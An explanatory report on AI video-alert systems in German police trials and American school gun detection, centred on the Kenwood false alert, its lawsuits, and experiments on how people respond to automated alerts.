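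Berlin's police president, Barbara Slowik Meisel, said the force needed the technology because nearly 600 officers were tied up guarding buildings. She said that if 99.9% of the alerts turned out to be false, the police would have to discuss whether the system was worthwhile. For now, the police plan to evaluate it themselves. One opposition member criticised this because the police have an interest in the result. Berlin has awarded the contract for the high-crime locations to another company, adesso, so its error rates may be higher or lower than Hamburg's.

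### What a trial would have to publish

At the hearing, Marx asked for figures that any scientific paper would contain: how many scenes the software examined, how many alerts it should have raised, how many it did raise and how many incidents it missed. Marx also asked how the developers had trained the software and where the test data came from. Knopp asked the police to define their categories. Hamburg's officers had classified alerts as relevant to the police, technically relevant or completely irrelevant, but without clear definitions they had to guess what a reasonable mistake by the software would look like.

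Staff should record technical false positives, such as a hug that the software takes for choking, separately from operational ones, such as a play fight that it correctly recognises as hitting. They should also record simulations and unanswered alerts separately, which would have made London's 1% much easier to interpret. The trial should report how many hours of footage the software analysed from each camera, and the date of every change to a threshold or detection zone.

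Missed incidents are harder to count when the events are rare. If Hamburg's cameras had run day and night and the software had missed eleven incidents, watching 100 randomly chosen hours of the roughly 8,800 recorded would probably have revealed none of them. Checking emergency calls and crime reports from the same square would be a better way to find them. Staged fights can also help, but software trained on acted scenes may detect them more reliably than real fights.

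A fair test also needs a comparison with officers working without alerts. Hamburg's officers used to watch the Hansaplatz cameras while doing paperwork, but the police have since set up a dedicated control room. If officers now notice more fights, the reason may be the extra attention rather than the alerts. Hamburg could separate the two effects by recording the alerts in alternate weeks without showing them to anyone, and comparing how many incidents officers found, and how quickly, in weeks with and without visible alerts.

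Finally, a trial should publish what people did after each alert, including how often they approached somebody who had done nothing. None of the three cities has published that number, although it is the one most relevant to whether officers trust the software too much. Berlin plans to make officers record, for every alert, why they did or did not send a patrol. Outside researchers could work out the missing figure from those records if the police let them compare the records with the video before it is deleted.

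## Gun-detection cameras in American schools

Baltimore County, Maryland, began running gun-detection software on its school cameras in 2023, and two years later Maryland's Office of the Inspector General for Education examined the outcomes of the alerts. The software comes from Omnilert, the Virginia company whose system raised the Kenwood alert. It covers all 165 of the county's public schools, on more than 7,000 cameras according to the district and 9,500 according to the inspector general. The record covers two years of ordinary school days, unlike those from the European trials.

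### What became of the alerts

Omnilert's monitoring staff, for whom the district budgets $560,000 a year, check the software's detections first. They forward some to the district's safety staff, who either cancel the alert or validate it and call the police. According to Matthews, the inspector general found that Omnilert's monitoring had filtered out 96% of the objects the software flagged. Of the alerts that reached the district between November 2023 and November 2025, fewer than 1% required a call to the police.

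If the two figures cover the same alerts, the monitoring staff forwarded 400 of every 10,000 objects the software flagged, and fewer than four of those 400 required the police.

The software may still raise few alerts per camera. The Baltimore Banner reports that staff have received thousands of alerts since 2023. If the total were 5,000 over two years, the software would have flagged about 125,000 objects, or one every 41 days for each of the 7,000 cameras. In the Paris metro, each video stream produced a false alert about every 12 days. An average school would have received slightly more than one forwarded alert a month. Few of these alerts need the police because people rarely carry a visible gun past a school camera.

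Four students who are suing Omnilert and the county over the Kenwood incident allege in their complaint that more than 99% of the alerts were false positives. The inspector general's finding was narrower. Matthews points out that some of the alerts involved replica weapons or objects that deserved a closer look. Alerts about replicas are operational false positives at most, like the one for a toy gun in Cannes. The district had warned people not to bring lookalikes to school, according to a news story on the website of FOP Lodge 4, a police union. A principal may therefore want to know about a plastic gun but not want anyone to call the police.

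The 1% is therefore the share of alerts that were operationally relevant, strictly defined as requiring the police. The detector's precision, the share of alerts that showed a real gun, could be much higher. It could also be lower than 1%, because staff may rightly call the police about an object that later turns out to be harmless.

Nobody has published how many of the alerts involved real guns. In the joint statement that Baltimore County Public Schools issued after the Kenwood incident, county councilman Julian Jones said that officials had shared examples in which Omnilert "helped prevent bad outcomes", but the statement describes none of them. The district's contract costs $2.6 million over three years, which at the assumed volume of alerts is at least $34,000 for each alert that requires the police. That would be cheap if even one of those alerts stopped a shooting, but the public record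 doesn't show whether any did.

### Omnilert's reviewers and a clarinet in Florida

Less than 1% of the alerts that reached Baltimore's staff needed the police, which is close to the share of alerts that were relevant in the Paris metro (0.7%) and Hamburg (0.8%). But operators in Paris and Hamburg received alerts straight from the software, while Omnilert's staff removed 24 of every 25 detections before Baltimore's staff saw any. If none of the removed detections needed the police, this screening raised the share of alerts that did 25-fold, from less than 0.04% to less than 1%. Nobody has reported how many of the removed detections, if any, were real guns.

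Company reviewers have good reason to forward an image when in doubt. If they discard a real gun, people may die, and the company may face a lawsuit. If they forward a bag of crisps, somebody at the school can still cancel the alert. That policy is sensible as long as everyone who receives the alert understands it as a request for a second look, but it becomes dangerous if they think a trained reviewer has confirmed a gun.

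A middle school in Florida went into lockdown in December 2025 after software from ZeroEyes, a competitor of Omnilert, flagged a clarinet as a gun. ZeroEyes also has people review detections before it alerts a school, and its reviewers had forwarded this one. The student was in costume for a dress-up day and was holding the clarinet like a rifle. A teacher who knew about the dress-up day would have had context missing from the image.

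### Kenwood, minute by minute

On 20 October 2025, four football players were waiting outside Kenwood High School for a ride home after practice. The table separates what the district and the inspector general have established from what the students allege in their complaint. No court has yet ruled on those allegations.

| Time | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert issues an alert about an object in a student's hand. Five district employees and ten from the county police department receive it. | District, inspector general |
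| | The software had put the probability of a gun at 90%, and Omnilert's reviewers had forwarded the image. | Complaint |
| 7:05–7:06 | The district's head of school safety, a safety manager and a police department employee who works with schools review the alert and cancel it. | District |
| | A text message announces the cancellation. | Inspector general |
| 7:17 | The principal reports the alert to the school resource officer, who calls the local precinct. | District |
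| | The principal sends the officer a screenshot from the alert, and the officer forwards it to the police. | Complaint |
| 7:23 | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon. | District |
| After 7:23 | At least six police cars pull up. Officers, several with guns drawn, order the four students to their knees, handcuff them and search them. They find no weapon. | Complaint |

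Afterwards officers showed one of the students, 16-year-old Taki Allen, the picture that had set off the alert. WMAR, a local television station, describes footage in which several officers study the picture and conclude that it looks more like a bag than a weapon. By then they had searched everyone and found nothing, so their conclusion is weak evidence of what they would have decided if they had seen the picture on the way there.

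According to the inspector general's report, the software detected the position and angle of Allen's hand, which was holding an unidentified item near his hip or pocket. The item stuck out slightly beyond his fingers. The inspector general denied that the software had simply mistaken a bag of crisps for a gun. Matthews adds that the object's reflective surface contributed. A company spokesperson blamed the lighting on the bag and other problems with the image. When police showed Allen the picture, he disagreed that the bag looked like a gun.

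Nobody had a gun, so the alert was false either way, but the distinction matters for preventing a repeat. If the hand's position was the main cause, adding pictures of snack packets to the training data would not help much, because a phone held the same way could trigger another false alert.

### Which checks worked

The district's safety staff correctly decided within two minutes that the gun was not real. If they had thought it was real, they would have called the police at about 7:06. The principal's report came eleven minutes later and did not make the school safer.

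The inspector general found that the principal checked the alert by opening the link in the text message, watching the video and pausing it to enlarge the image. The principal also tried to reach the safety staff. According to the principal's account in the inspector general's report, the cancellation went unnoticed until the police said they had cleared the school grounds.

The design of the messages probably contributed. The alert arrived as a text with a link to the video, and the cancellation as a separate text. Someone who has opened the video on a phone and zoomed in on a student's hand is no longer looking at the messages, and the inspector general concluded that this could cause a user to overlook the cancellation. Examining the picture closely therefore made the principal less likely to see that colleagues had already dismissed the alert.

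If the principal then sent a screenshot, as the students allege, that made the problem worse, because a screenshot doesn't update the way an alert in an open app can. Neither the school officer nor the precinct could have learned from it that the alert was no longer active.

The district expects administrators who are worried about an alert to contact the safety department, which alone decides whether to call the police. Not everyone seems to have understood this. In the early news story carried by FOP Lodge 4, the principal "followed protocol" by alerting the school officer. The district said it had trained administrators in person before the system went live, but the inspector general could not confirm this because there were no attendance logs. The investigators found that the district had held only a few meetings about the alert system and had given no individual training.

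The police could also have stopped the response. Ten people in the department had received the notification, and one department employee had helped to cancel the alert, but none of this information reached the officers on their way to the school. A call from the school officer or the precinct to the safety department would probably have prevented the response. The week after the incident, The Baltimore Banner quoted Jones, a former fire chief, as saying that when something really bad happens "you have multiple failure points".

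The inspector general recommended that staff use Omnilert's app instead of text messages, so that everyone sees alerts in the same format. The inspector general also asked the district to review how many people receive alerts, and to train its executives and the police twice a year. Sending fewer alerts to people who have no decision to make seems the most promising of these changes. The principal needed to know about a validated threat at the school, but had nothing to do while an alert was still under review. The district accepted the recommendations and said it had retrained all administrators and its police partners in November 2025.

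### Did anybody trust the software too much?

The Kenwood case partly fits the pattern of automation bias. The principal still reported the alert after studying a picture that showed no gun, and might have seen nothing alarming in the same picture without the software's warning. But the principal also did not know that the alert had been cancelled, and most people who believe a gun alert is still active and cannot reach the safety office would call somebody.

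The officers may not have trusted the software. Bot Mutiny's *Omnilert Sued Over AI Gun Alert on Doritos Bag* (2026), a summary of the Guardian's report on the complaint, lists alleged remarks by officers, including "AI is not the best" and "stupid AI cameras". *School's AI Surveillance System Flagged Student's Bag of Doritos as a Gun* (Simpson, 2026) adds that an officer thanked the students for not running away, because "that would have been a real problem".

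These remarks came after the search, so they don't show what the officers believed on the way. The officers may have known only that somebody had reported a weapon. Experiments have tested how strongly such wording affects what officers do. If they knew the report came from Omnilert, their low opinion of it made no difference, because they responded as they would to any report of an armed person. Teaching officers to doubt the software would not solve that problem unless the doubt also changed how they approached the people it flagged.

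The district's overall record is evidence that its staff did not generally over-trust the alerts. They resolved almost all of several thousand alerts without needing the police, even though Omnilert's reviewers had thought each one worth forwarding. If the safety staff at Kenwood saw the alleged score of 90%, they evidently did not treat it as a 90% chance of a gun.

### "As designed"

Omnilert has maintained that its system worked as designed at Kenwood, by detecting a possible threat and sending it to people for review. Superintendent Myriam Rogers also told reporters that the program relies on human verification and "did what it was supposed to do". The police department said its officers had responded "appropriately and proportionally based on the information provided at the time".

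Omnilert's defence is reasonable for the detector. A system that relies on people to reject false detections will produce some, and the people assigned to do so rejected this one quickly. The defence is weaker for the product as a whole, because customers also buy the notifications, and the inspector general found that their design could lead users to miss a cancellation. Similarly, the police statement may be a fair account of the officers who arrived at 7:23, but their department had better information than it gave them.

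The investigators also examined claims that the software targets disadvantaged students and students of colour. They concluded that Omnilert "did not show any bias" because it does not use race or gender and focuses on a moving object. Allen and the other three students are Black. Allen's grandfather, Lamont Davis, said after the report's release that he still believed racial bias had played a part. He was sceptical about using the technology on Black people, particularly those with dark skin, and questioned whether the principal would have alerted the authorities if the boys had been white.

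The reason given for the finding is inconclusive, because software can make more errors with one racial group than another without receiving any information about race. For instance, a dark object may be harder to make out against a dark hand in poor light. Jain and colleagues tested vision-language models whose recommendations varied with the racial make-up of a neighbourhood, although the prompts never mentioned the neighbourhood. A proper test would compare how often the software wrongly flags students with lighter and darker skin over the same hours of footage, and could start with the district's thousands of alerts. Davis's question about the principal concerns a person's judgement, and neither a finding about the software nor a single incident can answer it.

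### The lawsuit

The students sued on 17 November 2026 in the Circuit Court for Baltimore County. The defendants include Omnilert, the county, the school board, and individual school and police officials. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, which represents the students, lists three main claims on its page *Omnilert Litigation*: that police unlawfully stopped and searched the students, that school officials lacked adequate procedures to prevent an armed response to a false alert, and that Omnilert provided its services negligently.

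The students want damages and a court order barring the county and its schools from using Omnilert or similar systems until they have adequate training and adequate procedures for verifying alerts and communicating cancellations. Most of these conditions concern what people do after the software makes a mistake.

The negligence claim against Omnilert will probably depend more on the detector and its reviewers. According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint contrasts the false alerts with marketing in which Omnilert promised "reliable 24x7 monitoring" and the ability to distinguish guns from phones, hand tools and common office objects. A product could make those distinctions well and still produce Baltimore's record of false alerts, because harmless objects far outnumber guns. A buyer who read the marketing would be unlikely to expect that, so an estimate of false alerts per school would have been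 more honest.

Bot Mutiny reports that an Omnilert spokesperson apologised for the fright the students and their families had suffered, and said the company was studying the complaint. The students say the system is still running at Kenwood. In November 2025, The Baltimore Banner reported that Allen was in therapy and avoided the benches where police had stopped the group.

### A gun the cameras missed

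Omnilert also faces a lawsuit over a missed gun. In January 2025, a 17-year-old shot and killed Josselin Corea Escalante, a 16-year-old student at Antioch High School in Nashville, Tennessee, and then fatally shot himself. A student injured in the attack sued Omnilert and the company that installed and maintained the system in May 2026. According to the lawsuit, the software was running but did not detect the handgun before the first shot. PCWPlus' *Pert indított egy iskolai lövöldözés túlélője az AI-fegyverfelismerő cég ellen* reports that the system cost more than a million dollars.

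The plaintiff alleges that Omnilert failed to disclose how much its detector depends on camera placement, lighting, distance, angle, and how much of the weapon is visible. No court has ruled on this allegation. The limitations are plausible, because a similar detector in Cannes missed guns that police officers carried close to their bodies.

Raising the alert threshold after Kenwood would lead to fewer false alerts but more missed guns, and lowering it after Antioch would do the opposite. Neither change would help detect a gun in a pocket or outside the camera's view. Better camera positions could reduce both kinds of error, but nobody has published a comparison from American schools showing by how much.

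Direct Message News mentions a Pennsylvania school that recently switched off a rival system because it flagged binders and water bottles. These objects typically set off walk-through scanners, which do not analyse video, so the case is probably weak evidence about cameras.

### Cases without totals

The public knows about the Kenwood, clarinet and Antioch incidents because each was dramatic. AI Incident Database's *Taki Allen* lists three reports about the Kenwood alert, but nobody has a reason to report an alert that a safety manager simply cancels. A collection of reported incidents will therefore make the typical false alert look far more harmful than it is. It may also omit real harm, such as a search that frightened a student whose family never complained.

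It is also hard to estimate from individual incidents how often a system fails. Baltimore County has one publicly known case in which police held students at gunpoint over a false Omnilert alert. Against 5,000 forwarded alerts, that would be a rate of 0.02%, but an estimate based on a single case is very uncertain. Two more years under the same conditions could easily bring no such stops, or as many as five. The rate of missed guns is even harder to estimate, because a school usually finds out about one only if somebody fires or reports it. The one missed gun at Antioch could have been one of two guns that passed the cameras that year or one of fifty, and the detector's sensitivity would be very different in each case.

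The Maryland General Assembly (2025) passed a law requiring a two-year study of ways to detect deadly weapons in public middle and high schools, including software that uses AI. The law keeps the information collected out of the public record, and the Maryland Center for School Safety's *MCSS Interim Report 2025* (2025) confirms that the study's published reports will not contain specific information about individual schools or school systems. There is good reason to keep some of it secret, since an attacker could exploit a list of entrances where the cameras perform badly. But the center could publish statewide totals of alerts, cancellations, police responses and real guns without identifying any school.

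## Experiments on how people respond to automated alerts

Records from schools and control rooms seldom show why someone passed an alert along, because nobody knows what that person would have done without it. The Kenwood principal might have reported the same picture if a colleague had sent it. In an experiment, researchers can show similar people the same pictures with and without an alert, and they know in advance which alerts are false.

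Automation bias can lead people to act on a wrong alert (an error of commission) or to overlook something because the system raised no alert (an error of omission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999) found both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?*, an experiment in which people monitored instruments during a simulated flight. Some had help from a very reliable but imperfect computer. They missed events that the computer failed to report, and they followed wrong recommendations that other, fully reliable instruments contradicted. This is the classic evidence for automation bias, but the computer was nearly always right, so the participants' experience was very different from that of someone who handles gun alerts all day.

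### Watching video with an automated aid

Few experiments involve people watching security video. In *Semi-automated CCTV surveillance*, Dadashi, Stedmon and Pridmore (2013) simulated a system that helped people detect events and track them across the screen. They varied the confidence information that the system displayed. When this information was reliable, participants' workload fell significantly and they had more capacity for a second task.

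This supports showing operators a score, which SNCF's system did not do. But the benefit depended on how reliable the information was, and a detector's score can be badly miscalibrated. An operator with a lower workload may also be checking less, so a live test would have to measure both how many false alerts operators accept and how tired they feel.

Ameen, Stone and colleagues (2024), in *Hybrid Security Systems*, recruited 30 students and residents in Iowa and trained half of them to spot abnormal behaviour in crowds. Four days later, everyone watched a 20-minute video and pointed out behaviour that could disturb the crowd. Two weeks later, they watched it again with the software's detections added. The table shows how their results changed.

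| Change when the software helped | Untrained people | Trained people |
|---|---|---|
| Correct reports | +14.5 | +18.3 |
| Mistaken reports | +8.6 | No significant change |
| Response time | −1.8 seconds | −1.1 seconds |
| Confidence in own decisions, out of 100 | +22 | No change |

The untrained group became much more confident while making more mistakes. About 63% of their additional reports were correct, but the video contained dozens of abnormal behaviours in 20 minutes. In a control room with one incident a day, operators would have few correct reports to add, and their extra mistakes could easily outnumber them.

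Participants always used the software last, so practice could explain some of the extra correct reports. It explains the extra mistakes less naturally, because only the untrained group made them. With about 15 people in each group, the experiment is too small to establish whether training protects operators against false detections, but it gives a reason to test this.

In the newest work, *Gaze-aware support for security surveillance*, Marois, Lafond and Tremblay (2026) tested a different kind of alert at Quebec City's airport, where the video wall shows 60 cameras. Their system, Scantracker, follows the operator's eyes. A headset marks cameras the operator has neglected, warns of staring at one camera for too long, and suggests a break when the operator's attention seems to fade. Four operators used the headset and six worked without it, depending on their shifts. The operators' feedback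 suggested that the tool had potential, but the researchers did not set out to measure how many incidents operators detected, and for security reasons they could not intervene in real surveillance.

An earlier laboratory test of Scantracker did measure how many incidents people detected. Participants watched a simulated city with eight cameras, where incidents such as fires and fights occurred. According to Marois and colleagues, those who received the alerts searched the screens faster but detected no more incidents. Reminding operators to look at quiet cameras may therefore not prevent errors of omission, because looking at a camera more often does not guarantee that they will recognise an incident on it.

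### Airport screeners and misplaced alarms

Researchers have run more experiments on X-ray screening, which resembles gun detection because the software marks a suspicious shape and a person has to decide whether it is dangerous. The main differences are that the X-ray image is still and that a colleague can open the bag.

Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, tested 112 professional screeners at an international airport and analysed the results of 99. Each screener judged 534 bags, with 15 seconds for each bag. Of these bags, 64 contained a bomb, 32 a gun and 32 a knife. Simulated software drew a red frame around anything that might be explosive. It marked 48 of the 64 bombs and raised 32 false alarms, so 60% of its alarms were correct.

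The researchers divided the screeners into three groups, which differed only in where the 32 false alarms appeared. For one group, all of them were on harmless bags. For another, they were all on bags with a gun or knife elsewhere in the picture, an error the researchers call a miscue. The third group saw 16 of each. The screeners knew that all these errors could happen and had practised on 66 bags with feedback.

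Knife detection was about 8 percentage points lower in the two groups with miscues. Detection of guns, which are larger and easier to recognise, fell less. At most half of the knife bags carried a misplaced frame, so detection probably fell by more than this average on those bags. Screeners probably looked at the harmless object in the frame and stopped searching before they reached the knife.

The screeners seem to have rarely trusted the software blindly. They accepted far fewer false alarms than true ones. The group with 32 false alarms on harmless bags did not reject significantly more harmless bags than the group with none, although accepting every false alarm would have raised its false-positive rate by about 8 percentage points. The screeners found between 90% and 93% of the bombs while the software marked only 75%, so they found at least 60% of those it missed.

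So false alarms can do harm by using up a person's attention, even when the person doesn't believe them. Security camera software could have a similar effect if it highlighted an abandoned bag while a theft took place in another corner. The experiment gives only limited support to SNCF's preference for unmarked pictures, because it did not compare marked alarms with unmarked ones, and screeners might have missed more bombs without the frame. Huegli and colleagues point out that radiologists, too, benefited from computer marks on X-rays mainly when the marks were in the right place.

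Other experiments have tried to separate compliance (acting when the system raises an alert) from reliance (not acting when it is silent). One might expect false alarms to weaken compliance and missed events to weaken reliance. Some earlier evidence suggested that false alarms do more damage overall than missed events, because people stop using the system altogether.

In *No tendency for human operators to agree with automation*, Bartlett and McCarley (2018) used simulated baggage screening to compare how an automated aid's false alarms and misses affect the people using it. Participants worked without an aid, with one prone to false alarms, or with one prone to misses. A points system encouraged some participants to report anything doubtful and others to report only clear cases. Both groups reported targets faster with the aid prone to misses. But neither accuracy nor response times showed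 a general difference between the effects of false alarms and misses. A supplier therefore can't assume that people will use a system better if it replaces false alarms with misses, and the missed events also cause harm.

### Better aids and smaller human contributions

As software improves, a person whose main job is to correct it has fewer errors to correct, but may also become worse at correcting them. Zhou (2026) studied this in *Human–AI Collaboration in Automated X-Ray Screening*, with 18 graduate students screening simulated subway baggage. Three groups of six used software that was correct in 70%, 80% or 90% of all cases, and had nine seconds for each picture.

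Zhou measured performance by how well people separated dangerous bags from harmless ones, using a score from signal detection theory:

d′ = z(share of dangerous bags reported) − z(share of harmless bags reported)

The function z converts each share into a position on a bell curve. A person who reports both kinds of bag equally often scores zero, and one who reports 90% of dangerous bags and 10% of harmless ones scores 2.56. The table gives the results for an aid that displayed only "Danger" or "Safe".

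| Aid's overall accuracy | Share of "Danger" messages that were correct | Aid's score by itself | Improvement when a person made the decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 50% | 1.05 | about 70% |
| 80% | 63% | 1.68 | about 41% |
| 90% | 79% | 2.56 | about 11% |

The students with the least accurate aid said they had little confidence in it and felt they had to check every "Safe" picture. Those with the most accurate aid were willing to follow its advice. Following a good aid is reasonable and makes people more efficient, but it also means people miss the errors it still makes.

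A second version of the display added "Warning" and "Possible safe" for when the aid was less certain. With the 90% aid, the students then scored only 1.87, much worse than the aid would have scored alone, so they must have overruled a lot of correct advice. Together with the CCTV simulation by Dadashi and colleagues, this suggests that information about uncertainty can reduce effort without always improving decisions. But with six people in each group, one or two unusual participants could have changed the pattern. Zhou also excluded a participant for being less accurate than the aid, which makes human review look slightly better than it was.

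### Why over-trust should be rare, and when it survives

People who receive many false alarms tend to stop responding to alarms. Huegli and colleagues cite a series of experiments that found this cry-wolf effect. In one of the best known, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) found that most people responded to alarms about as often as the alarms were true. At that rate, an operator whose alerts are relevant 1% of the time would act on about 1% of them. The Paris metro's operators came close to this rate, but they could see the picture, which gave them better grounds for dismissing an alert than the system's poor record.

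*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin, 2026) cites a review by Lyell and Coiera (2016), which found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with an aid that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied. People learn how much to trust an aid by seeing it fail, which is why Huegli and colleagues argue that screeners cannot become complacent when only 48 of 80 alarms are correct.

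The laboratory aids were also much more precise than a camera system would be. The simulated explosives detector had a sensitivity of 75% and a false-positive rate of 7%. About six in ten of its alarms were correct in the experiment, but only about one in 930 would be if one bag in 10,000 contained a bomb. Huegli and colleagues expect rarer targets to increase the harm from misplaced alarms, because people search less well when they rarely find anything.

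Attention and workload also affect how carefully people check automated output. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), Parasuraman and Manzey's 2010 review of work in aviation, medicine and the military attributed automation bias to how people divide their attention, and found that people skip independent checks especially when they are under mental strain. Control room operators are often under such strain. Hodgetts, Vachon and colleagues report in *See no evil* that one operator may be responsible for as many as 175 cameras, while in experiments performance already falls when people monitor four scenes at once.

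*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), which examines automation bias among people who assess tissue samples with AI, describes the evidence on time pressure as mixed and suggests that its effect depends on the task. The effect of effort is clearer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI. They corrected fewer wrong labels when a correction took extra work, and when they viewed AI more favourably. A control room could similarly discourage operators from dismissing false alerts by requiring a written reason for each dismissal but letting them forward an alert with one click.

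None of this explains why anyone would over-trust a system that is usually wrong. There are four plausible reasons, some with better experimental support than others.

A school employee may sensibly report a picture that probably shows nothing dangerous, because missing a real gun is much worse than forwarding a false alert. The employee has judged the evidence correctly, so this is not over-trust, but the report could still send armed police to a harmless teenager.

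Researchers can separate how much people believe an alert from how cautious they are by changing the rewards for each kind of error, as Bartlett and McCarley did. Their points system did not make people favour an aid that shared their own leaning towards or against reporting. In another online experiment, with 400 participants, *Effect of AI Performance, Risk Perception, and Trust on Human Dependence* varied the false-positive rate of an aid for spotting synthetic images and how risky the situation seemed. The two factors interacted, so the same error rate can lead to different decisions when people think more is at stake. The stakes were pretend, however, and neither experiment reproduced anything like the fear of missing a school shooting. To find out whether a real operator over-trusts an alert, a researcher would have to ask how likely the operator thinks it is that there is a gun, as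 well as record whether they forward the picture.

The airport screeners learned during practice which of their decisions were wrong, but CCTV operators usually don't get this feedback. Marois and colleagues cite a French study which found that an operator in a local police station might encounter one critical incident every four days. If an operator dismisses an alert and nobody reports a crime, the decision looks correct even if it was wrong. If they forward a doubtful alert, they don't learn whether they were right unless someone tells them what the patrol found.

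A lack of feedback could prolong over-trust, but it could equally prolong unjustified distrust. This explanation applies mainly to doubtful alerts, because operators learn from obvious mistakes that the software is fallible, even without feedback. None of the experiments discussed here compared operators who received feedback with operators who did not, so the explanation remains largely untested.

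**Ambiguous images.** The evidence is better here, and much of it comes from face recognition, in which software compares two photographs and a person checks whether they show the same face. In *Detection of false positives by human reviewers*, Edakoth, Howard and colleagues (2026) asked each of 801 untrained people to judge 12 pairs of faces that commercial software had matched. Nine of the 12 were false matches. The reviewers did not know the software's result for any pair.

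Reviewers accepted 8.5% of the false matches at a looser threshold and 21% at the strictest one tested. Raising the threshold removes the more obvious false matches, so those that remain look more convincing to people as well as to the software. Reviewers also did nearly twice as badly with some software as with other software of similar accuracy. They recognised only 67% of the true matches, so using them as a filter would also have meant dismissing many true matches.

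Raising the threshold was still worthwhile. If software makes one false match in 1,000 comparisons and reviewers accept 8.5% of those false matches, about 85 get through per million comparisons. At one false match in 100,000 and an acceptance rate of 21%, about two get through. But a false match that gets past both the stricter software and a reviewer looks more trustworthy than one from the looser system, even though the reviewer was more likely to be fooled by it. Gun alerts could have a similar problem. If company reviewers remove the obvious umbrellas and phones, the school receives fewer false alerts, but those that remain will be harder to recognise as false.

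Studies of professional face examiners have had similar results. *What Happens to Accuracy When Photo Lineups Contain Non-Mated Rank-One Images* (2026) describes a study in which newer, more accurate software made the examiners' task harder because its candidate lists contained more lookalikes. In another study, Australian government examiners made more false identifications and found fewer correct matches when the software gave them a longer list of candidates.

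Edakoth and colleagues left out labels showing the software's decision because earlier work had found that such labels affect people's judgments. Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin (2020), in *Human-Algorithm Teaming in Face Recognition*, told people that a computer or a human had judged two faces to be the same or different, then asked them to rate how similar the faces were. A "same" label made people more willing to call the pair a match, but no worse at telling true matches from false ones. The effect was the same whether they thought the label came from a computer or a person.

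The label changed how readily people answered "same". This can change the answer for a pair of faces that is hard to judge, but rarely for two faces that are obviously different. An alert could affect security staff in the same way, changing their decision about a blurred object in somebody's hand but not about a cleaner's bucket. Most of the pictures the French operators dismissed were clear, so their dismissals fit well with the laboratory evidence for bias.

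Experience may help operators judge unclear footage. In the University of Bristol's *'Waiting strategy' helps street camera operators to judge suspicious events*, operators from Manchester's control room watched 80 one-minute clips and rated how suspicious each was. They looked at the relevant part of the scene earlier than untrained people, but waited about two seconds before judging it. They were also much more consistent when the footage was ambiguous. The experiment involved no automated alerts, so it doesn't show whether operators would still wait if software had already labelled the event a fight.

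The person who sees hundreds of false alerts is often not the one who decides whether to send armed police. A head teacher may receive one alert a month, and a patrol officer may never have received one. The cry-wolf effect depends on experience of earlier false alerts, so it doesn't apply to them. They may also neglect the base rate and read a score of 90% as a 90% chance that there is a gun. An operator with a year's experience knows without calculating that the score doesn't mean this.

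The experiments support this explanation indirectly. Zhou's participants, who were told how reliable their aid was, and the airport screeners, who had instructions and practice, adjusted well to their aid's weaknesses. Kahn and colleagues found that military cadets relied on an unfamiliar adviser more when the instructions described it as thoroughly tested. A school principal who knows a product only from its marketing would have to judge it in much the same way. None of these experiments ran the simple, direct test of showing the same doubtful alert to people who had handled 500 false ones and to people who had handled none.

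### Police officers, cadets and officials

In *'Just like I thought'* (2023), Selten, Robeer and Grimmelikhuijsen tested Dutch police officers with a realistic imitation of a predictive policing system, which recommends where or how to direct police work. They varied whether the recommendation agreed with the officers' professional intuition and whether it came with an explanation. The officers trusted and followed recommendations that matched what they already thought. Otherwise, they kept to their own judgement, whether or not the recommendation was explained.

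This is evidence that police officers do not blindly obey a computer, but a false alert can still reinforce a mistaken suspicion. Hodgetts and colleagues describe research in which CCTV operators paid particular attention to young men, especially those in hooded sweatshirts and baseball caps, and suggest that such biases grow stronger when operators are overloaded. If officers follow the alerts that match their expectations, they will be least likely to question false alerts about these young men. The overall rate at which officers dismiss alerts could hide this pattern.

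Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2023) tested for automation bias in decisions about schoolteachers. Participants received a prediction of a teacher's performance, from either an algorithm or a human expert, that contradicted other evidence. They did not follow the algorithm more than the expert. In a second experiment, participants were more inclined to follow a prediction of poor performance when the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or a human expert. A third experiment, with 1,345 civil servants, found neither automation bias nor this selective use of advice. It took place soon after a Dutch scandal over a discriminatory algorithm in the childcare benefits system, which may have made the participants more careful.

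These studies compare a machine's advice with a human's, so they could miss an effect that both have. If people accept 30% of wrong advice from either source, the comparison will show no automation bias. But it makes little difference to a student stopped by police over a false alert whether the officer would have believed a human guard just as readily.

Kahn and colleagues measured how often people changed a correct answer after bad advice. They asked 236 cadets at West Point, the American army academy, to decide whether an aircraft was friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. The cadets had ten seconds or less to answer, then received advice from an AI or a human analyst. The researchers compared them with 702 members of the public of similar age and education in nine countries, who had done the same task three years earlier.

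In the easier trials with AI advice, the public switched to a wrong answer 9.0% of the time and the cadets 3.9% of the time. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. For trials in which the AI was wrong, the researchers' model estimated rates of 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets, after adjusting for differences such as age and trust in AI. AI advisers influenced each group about as much as human advisers did.

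Kahn and colleagues suggest that the cadets' training protected them. That is possible, but the cadets were also much better at the task to begin with. In practice, they identified 77% of aircraft correctly, compared with 52% for the public. With only two possible answers, 52% is hardly better than guessing, and someone who is guessing has good reason to take advice. The statistical adjustment for practice scores may not have fully removed this difference.

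They also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, much more often than they accepted wrong advice. This figure probably overstates their distrust. The number of trials behind it is about what one would expect if it covered every easy trial with AI advice, including those in which a participant had already given the AI's answer and had nothing to change. The more useful finding here is that even cadets who could identify most aircraft themselves sometimes gave up a correct answer because an AI disagreed.

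People generally seem less prone to automation bias when they know their task well. The *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counted nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Most of the nine tested people without experience of the task, often online workers who earn more by finishing quickly. All four studies that found no automation bias used experts doing something close to their real work, and three other studies with such experts found only weak signs of it. The airport experiment is therefore a better guide to an experienced control room than the tests with students. Those tests may be a better guide to school staff, who have other jobs and little training in judging pictures of guns.

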